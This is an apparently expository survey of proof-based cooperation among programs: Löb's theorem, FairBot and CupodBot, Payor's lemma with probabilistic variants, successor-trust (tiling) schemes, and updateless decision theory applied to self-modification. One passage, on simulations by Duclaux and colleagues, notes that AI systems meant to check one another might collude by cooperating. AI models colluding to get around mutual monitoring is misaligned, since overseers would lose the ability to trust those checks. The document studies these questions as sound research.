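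Let C be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and suppose for now that FairBot can search through all proofs.

1. If C has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates. PA can verify this from FairBot's code, so PA proves □C → C.
2. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.
3. FairBot therefore finds a proof of C, and both copies cooperate.

The programs don't have to be identical. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. If PA proves □B → A and □A → B, then it proves □(A and B) → (A and B), so by Löb's theorem, it proves both A and B.

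### Proofs of limited length

A real program has to stop searching at some point. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters. Critch's 2016 theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, and a computable function f that grows fast enough:

If PA proves □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for all k, then PA proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

The proof follows the eleven lines of Löb's argument while counting characters. In place of the sentence ψ, it uses a formula with

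ψ(k) ↔ (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k)),

where g grows more slowly than f. The count stays low because the argument deals with all values of k at once. Applying a general result to one particular k adds a number of characters proportional to the number of digits in k. For k = 10¹⁰⁰ that is 333 binary digits, while the budget is 10¹⁰⁰ characters.

If f(k) = k and p(k) is the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself, the theorem shows that two copies cooperate when k is large enough. Critch extended this to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof of the other's cooperation, provided each allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

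One step uses a version of D3 that accounts for proof length. If φ has a proof of n characters, the system must be able to prove that fact with a sufficiently short proof. Critch expected the length of this second proof to be proportional to n in a well-designed system but did not prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption by proving that, in a specific proof system, PA with names for the two actions, the length is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16. This bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any power of log k is smaller than k once k is large enough.

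The threshold implied by "eventually" may be very large. For comparison, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k reaches about 3.5 × 10³² symbols, or roughly 2¹⁰⁸. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value, so it can't be used to predict what a program with a realistic limit would do. The proof checker Lean verified the entire proof, which is about 159,000 lines long, most of them written by AI agents.

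Löb's theorem can also guarantee a bad outcome. A program that defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" will defect against every opponent. A proof that the program defects is enough to prove this conditional, because its "if" part is then false. So the program defects if there is a short enough proof that it defects, and by Löb's theorem it does defect. An earlier paper by Critch and others had instead stated that the program would cooperate with one that always cooperates.

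Duclaux and colleagues also settled an open problem about CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Suppose CupodBot meets FairBot and both have the same limit. FairBot looks for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with FairBot", and CupodBot looks for a proof of "FairBot defects against CupodBot". Swapping "cooperates" and "defects" everywhere turns each program into the other, and a proof of either sentence into an equally long proof of the other. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though FairBot had proved that CupodBot cooperates. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

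It is much harder for a program to prove that another program's search fails. Suppose FairBot meets a program that cooperates because its own search, with the same limit k, found no proof. FairBot then needs a proof of at most k symbols that the other program's search fails. If it has one, PA also proves, in about k symbols, that no proof of about k symbols ends in a contradiction. PA can prove every such statement by checking all the cases, but nobody knows whether it can always do so in about k symbols. The obstacle from Gödel's second theorem therefore becomes a question about the length of proofs. Logical inductors avoid this question because they come to believe such statements without having the proofs.

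Programs may also be unsure which opponent they are facing. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight programs that receive only a probability distribution over their possible opponents. Each program cooperates if the probability that it faces an opponent it would cooperate with is at least α. With α = 0.8, full cooperation was impossible when the information removed 47% of the programs' uncertainty about their opponent, but every simulated population reached it at 48%. With α = 1, the programs had to know exactly which opponent they were facing. Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a risk because AI systems that are supposed to check one another might collude.

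### Payor's lemma

In these simulations, a program can be uncertain which opponent it faces, but it still needs a proof of what each possible opponent does. *Comparing Payor & Löb* describes cooperation through Löb's theorem as very fragile, because it can depend on which proof system each agent uses, even if both agents consider both systems almost certainly sound. Replacing proofs with high probabilities doesn't help, since the probabilistic form of Löb's theorem is false.

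In 2023 Critch published an alternative in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. It uses a lemma by James Payor:

If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

For the proof, assume that PA proves □(□x → x) → x. Then PA proves each of these lines.

1. x → (□x → x), because it is a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by D1 and D2 from line 1.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□x → x), by D1 from line 3.
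5. x, from line 4 and the assumption.

The proof uses neither the diagonal lemma nor D3, the condition □φ → □□φ, which probabilistic systems satisfy only with a small error.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains the lemma using the example of a group of people. Let x be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. According to the lemma, a group that cooperates once it has verified its own trustworthiness will cooperate.

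To apply this to three programs, let E be the statement that all three cooperate, and let □E mean that E is provable in each program's proof system. Each program cooperates if it can prove □E → E. Together these rules give □(□E → E) → E, so by the lemma all three cooperate. Critch estimated that this argument is about a third as long as one that first proves Löb's theorem.

A reader noticed that under this rule, a program that could prove that E has no proof would cooperate for no good reason, since □E → E would be true merely because its "if" part is false. This cannot happen when the programs share a consistent proof system. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that E has no proof would also prove the system consistent, and Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

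### The lemma with probabilities

Demski (2023), in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, replaced provability with high probability. Let B(x) mean P('x') > c, where c is a fixed number strictly between 0 and 1. The proof then needs two rules:

- if x is provable, so is P('x') = 1;
- if x → y is provable, so is P('x') ≤ P('y').

The first rule gives D1. Full D2 fails, because y can be less probable than both x → y and x. But Payor's proof uses D2 only in line 2, where the second rule is enough. Since x implies B(x) → x, that rule makes B(x) → x at least as probable as x. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the lemma holds for every c between 0 and 1.

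Demski was not satisfied that the assumptions were reasonable. The two rules are consistent, since giving every sentence probability 1 satisfies them, but they don't exclude that absurd assignment. To exclude it and get closer to ordinary probability, Demski wanted to add that refutable sentences have probability 0 and that

P(x) + P(y) = P(x and y) + P(x or y).

The post leaves open whether all four of Demski's rules are consistent together. They are, because the system RKf of Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb is consistent and its axioms imply all four. To derive the second rule, suppose RKf proves x → y. Then "not x, or y" has probability 1. This probability is at most (1 − P(x)) + P(y), so P(x) ≤ P(y).

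Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, argued that the lemma also holds in the 2013 logic of Christiano and co-authors. Kumar gave each agent its own threshold. If the thresholds are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, let e be the largest, 0.9. Each agent cooperates if it gives the sentence

P('E') > e → E

a probability above its own threshold. By the lemma, all of them cooperate.

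Kumar's proof treats "provable" and "has probability 1" as the same thing. Demski objected that they differ in the 2013 logic. In that logic, the sentence λ, which is equivalent to P('λ') < 1, has probability 1 but is neither provable nor true of the reasoner's actual probabilities. Kumar later added a note that the framing was somewhat confused, but stood by some of the core intuitions.

Using certainty in place of provability throughout repairs the argument. Suppose the reasoner is certain of B(B(x) → x) → x, and is also certain that its own probabilities are coherent, as a stronger version of the 2013 theorem allows. It is then certain of line 2, because x implies B(x) → x, and therefore certain of B(x) → x. By outer reflection it is also certain of B(B(x) → x), and so of x. Outer reflection alone is not quite enough, because if x and B(x) → x both have probability exactly c, the reasoner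 may place one infinitesimally above c and the other infinitesimally below, and then line 2 can fail.

More seriously, the probabilistic rule makes agents cooperate with known defectors. Suppose one member of the group provably always defects. E is then refutable and has probability 0, so the others are certain that P('E') is not above e. They are therefore certain of "if P('E') > e, then E", because its "if" part is false. This satisfies the condition for cooperating, so they cooperate and the defector exploits them.

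This is the odd case noted earlier in the proof-based rule. Proof-based programs avoid it because they can't prove that E has no proof, but a probabilistic reasoner can easily be certain that E is improbable. The same fact refuted the probabilistic form of Löb's theorem. If each agent had to find E likely before cooperating, E would behave like a truth-teller sentence, and the agents could consistently give it probability 0 and all defect.

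In the discussion of Kumar's post, a reader extended the rule to somewhat unreliable agents. If each of three agents cooperates with probability above 0.9 once its condition holds, then all three cooperate with probability above 0.7, and the argument still works with "E has a probability above 0.7" in place of E. Demski found it interesting that the method tolerates unreliable agents, but pointed out that the conclusion is weaker. The reasoner concludes only that cooperation is likely, so whether the agents will cooperate depends on how good its estimates are.

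*Probabilistic logic less than greater than oracles* tries to transfer the rule to agents with reflective oracles. Its author calls it a very unpolished draft that probably contains false claims. It asserts but does not prove that the agents will cooperate.

All these rules are also designed for games in which everybody knows in advance what counts as cooperating. With Löb's theorem, an agent can make decisions more generally, by searching for proofs of what would follow from each action and taking the action with the best provable consequence. *Comparing Payor & Löb* tries to construct a similar general method from Payor's lemma, but does not arrive at one for probabilities.

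### Ways around the obstacle for proof-based agents

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* suggests a way for an agent to accept a successor without requiring a proof that the successor is safe. Program X accepts a successor Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts an exact copy of itself, because the copy can't lose in fewer steps than X. It also accepts any program that PA proves never loses and, according to the post, modified versions of itself.

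X can be shown to be safe by induction on the number of steps. X is built so that it can't lose in one step, and it accepts a successor only if it can prove that the successor is no worse. If PA is sound, the successor can't lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two. Then the successor can't lose in two steps, so X can't lose in three, and so on. X can't use this argument itself, because the argument relies on believing that PA is sound, but X doesn't need it to accept a successor.

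This method works for goals that an agent can fail at a definite time. An agent that never presses the button in the procrastination paradox doesn't fail at any particular step, so the rule would not stop it from waiting forever.

Other proposals change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* finds that a popular logic of belief is inconsistent once it allows self-reference, and recommends logics that give up one of Löb's conditions. One such logic, RKf, lacks D3. If we read □φ as "φ has probability 1", RKf proves that the agent is never certain of a contradiction.

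But even without D3, a consistent logic that satisfies D1 cannot prove the whole soundness schema. Let λ be equivalent to ¬□λ, and suppose a logic satisfies D1 and proves □φ → φ for every φ.

1. □λ implies λ by the schema, and λ implies ¬□λ. So the logic proves ¬□λ.
2. ¬□λ is equivalent to λ, so the logic proves λ.
3. By D1 it proves □λ, which contradicts line 1.

This argument uses neither D2 nor D3. So an agent that accepts that whatever it believes is true, and believes everything it proves, is inconsistent even if its logic blocks the proof of Löb's theorem. A logic without D3 can let an agent trust that its successor won't contradict itself, but not that everything its successor believes is true.

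### Agents that see no gain in changing themselves

In 2025, Demski and colleagues dropped proofs and studied agents that maximise expected utility. Such agents can have reasons besides Löb's theorem to want a successor unlike themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average. But an agent that updates on seeing heads refuses, because paying would then only lose it money. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays.

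Wei Dai's updateless decision theory removes this incentive. The agent chooses the response that is best according to its prior beliefs, as if it had committed in advance. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Demski and colleagues assume that an agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour. Since every policy that includes self-modification has the same outward behaviour as some ordinary policy, self-modification never gives a strict advantage. They do not find this result very satisfying, because a single decision settles everything and no agent has to trust another.

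The other version, UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately, so an agent has to predict what it will do on other occasions, which can lead it to choose badly. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will choose red on the other occasion with probability 0.7, red is worth $3.50 and green only $3, so it chooses red. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself, so any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude cases like this.

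The main theorem of Demski and colleagues states that, under suitable assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never gives a self-modifying action a higher expected utility than its best ordinary action. These assumptions include a coherent prior and logical omniscience, meaning knowledge of every logical fact. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one later observation, and may not install a further self-modification.

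1. The modifying action is worth as much as an ordinary action that looks the same from outside, given that the agent responds with r later anyway. This is a fairness assumption.
2. That is at most the value of the best pair of responses, one for now and one for later.
3. The best pair is worth no more than choosing well now and later giving "whichever response belongs to the best pair". Demski and colleagues call this assumption faith in joint argmax.
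4. The response that belongs to the best pair is also the one that looks best when the agent considers the later observation alone. This assumption excludes cases like the two buttons.
5. The agent knows that it will choose the response that looks best later, so assuming that it does changes nothing.
6. The modifying action is therefore worth at most as much as the best ordinary action.

Line 3 serves the same purpose as the soundness schema did for proof-based agents. An omniscient agent knows which response the description in quotation marks refers to, so the two values are equal. But suppose an agent assigns a value of 7 to turning left tomorrow and 5 to turning right, and has not yet worked out which its own rule will choose. If it considers both equally likely, it assigns a value of 6 to leaving the choice to the rule, so it would rather fix "left" now. Omniscience removes this problem,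 but it also lets the agent work out everything its successor will do, whereas the Vingean principle requires trust in a successor whose actions the agent can't predict.

### Replacing omniscience with learning

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a preliminary web draft, tries to extend the theorem to an agent that learns its probabilities from a logical inductor. Its first result is sound. If line 3 holds only up to an error of ε, and the other lines hold exactly, then no self-modification looks better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. The bound stays at ε because the later lines don't increase the error.

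The draft then allows errors in the other lines and argues that the average of all the errors over time goes to 0. This part has two gaps. It assumes that the best action is never a self-modification, which is almost what the theorem is supposed to prove. The draft therefore shows at most that an agent's estimates come to reflect this assumed fact.

The draft also relies on the agent learning the true value of each combination of responses, including combinations with the outward behaviour of a self-modification. But the learning condition covers only the rounds in which the agent chooses a given combination, so it does not constrain the agent's estimate for a combination it tries only a few times or never. Wyeth's agent on the island had the same problem, because it never found out what would happen if it jumped into the water. The draft proposes a different version in which the agent has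 to explore, which could help, but exploring self-modifications requires carrying some of them out.

Even a complete proof of this kind would leave a difficulty, because an average error that goes to 0 still allows infinitely many large errors if they become rare enough. Suppose an agent badly overrates a self-modification in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. It makes only six such errors in the first million rounds, but the first could already have led it to replace itself with an agent that works differently, and the theorem would no longer apply after that.
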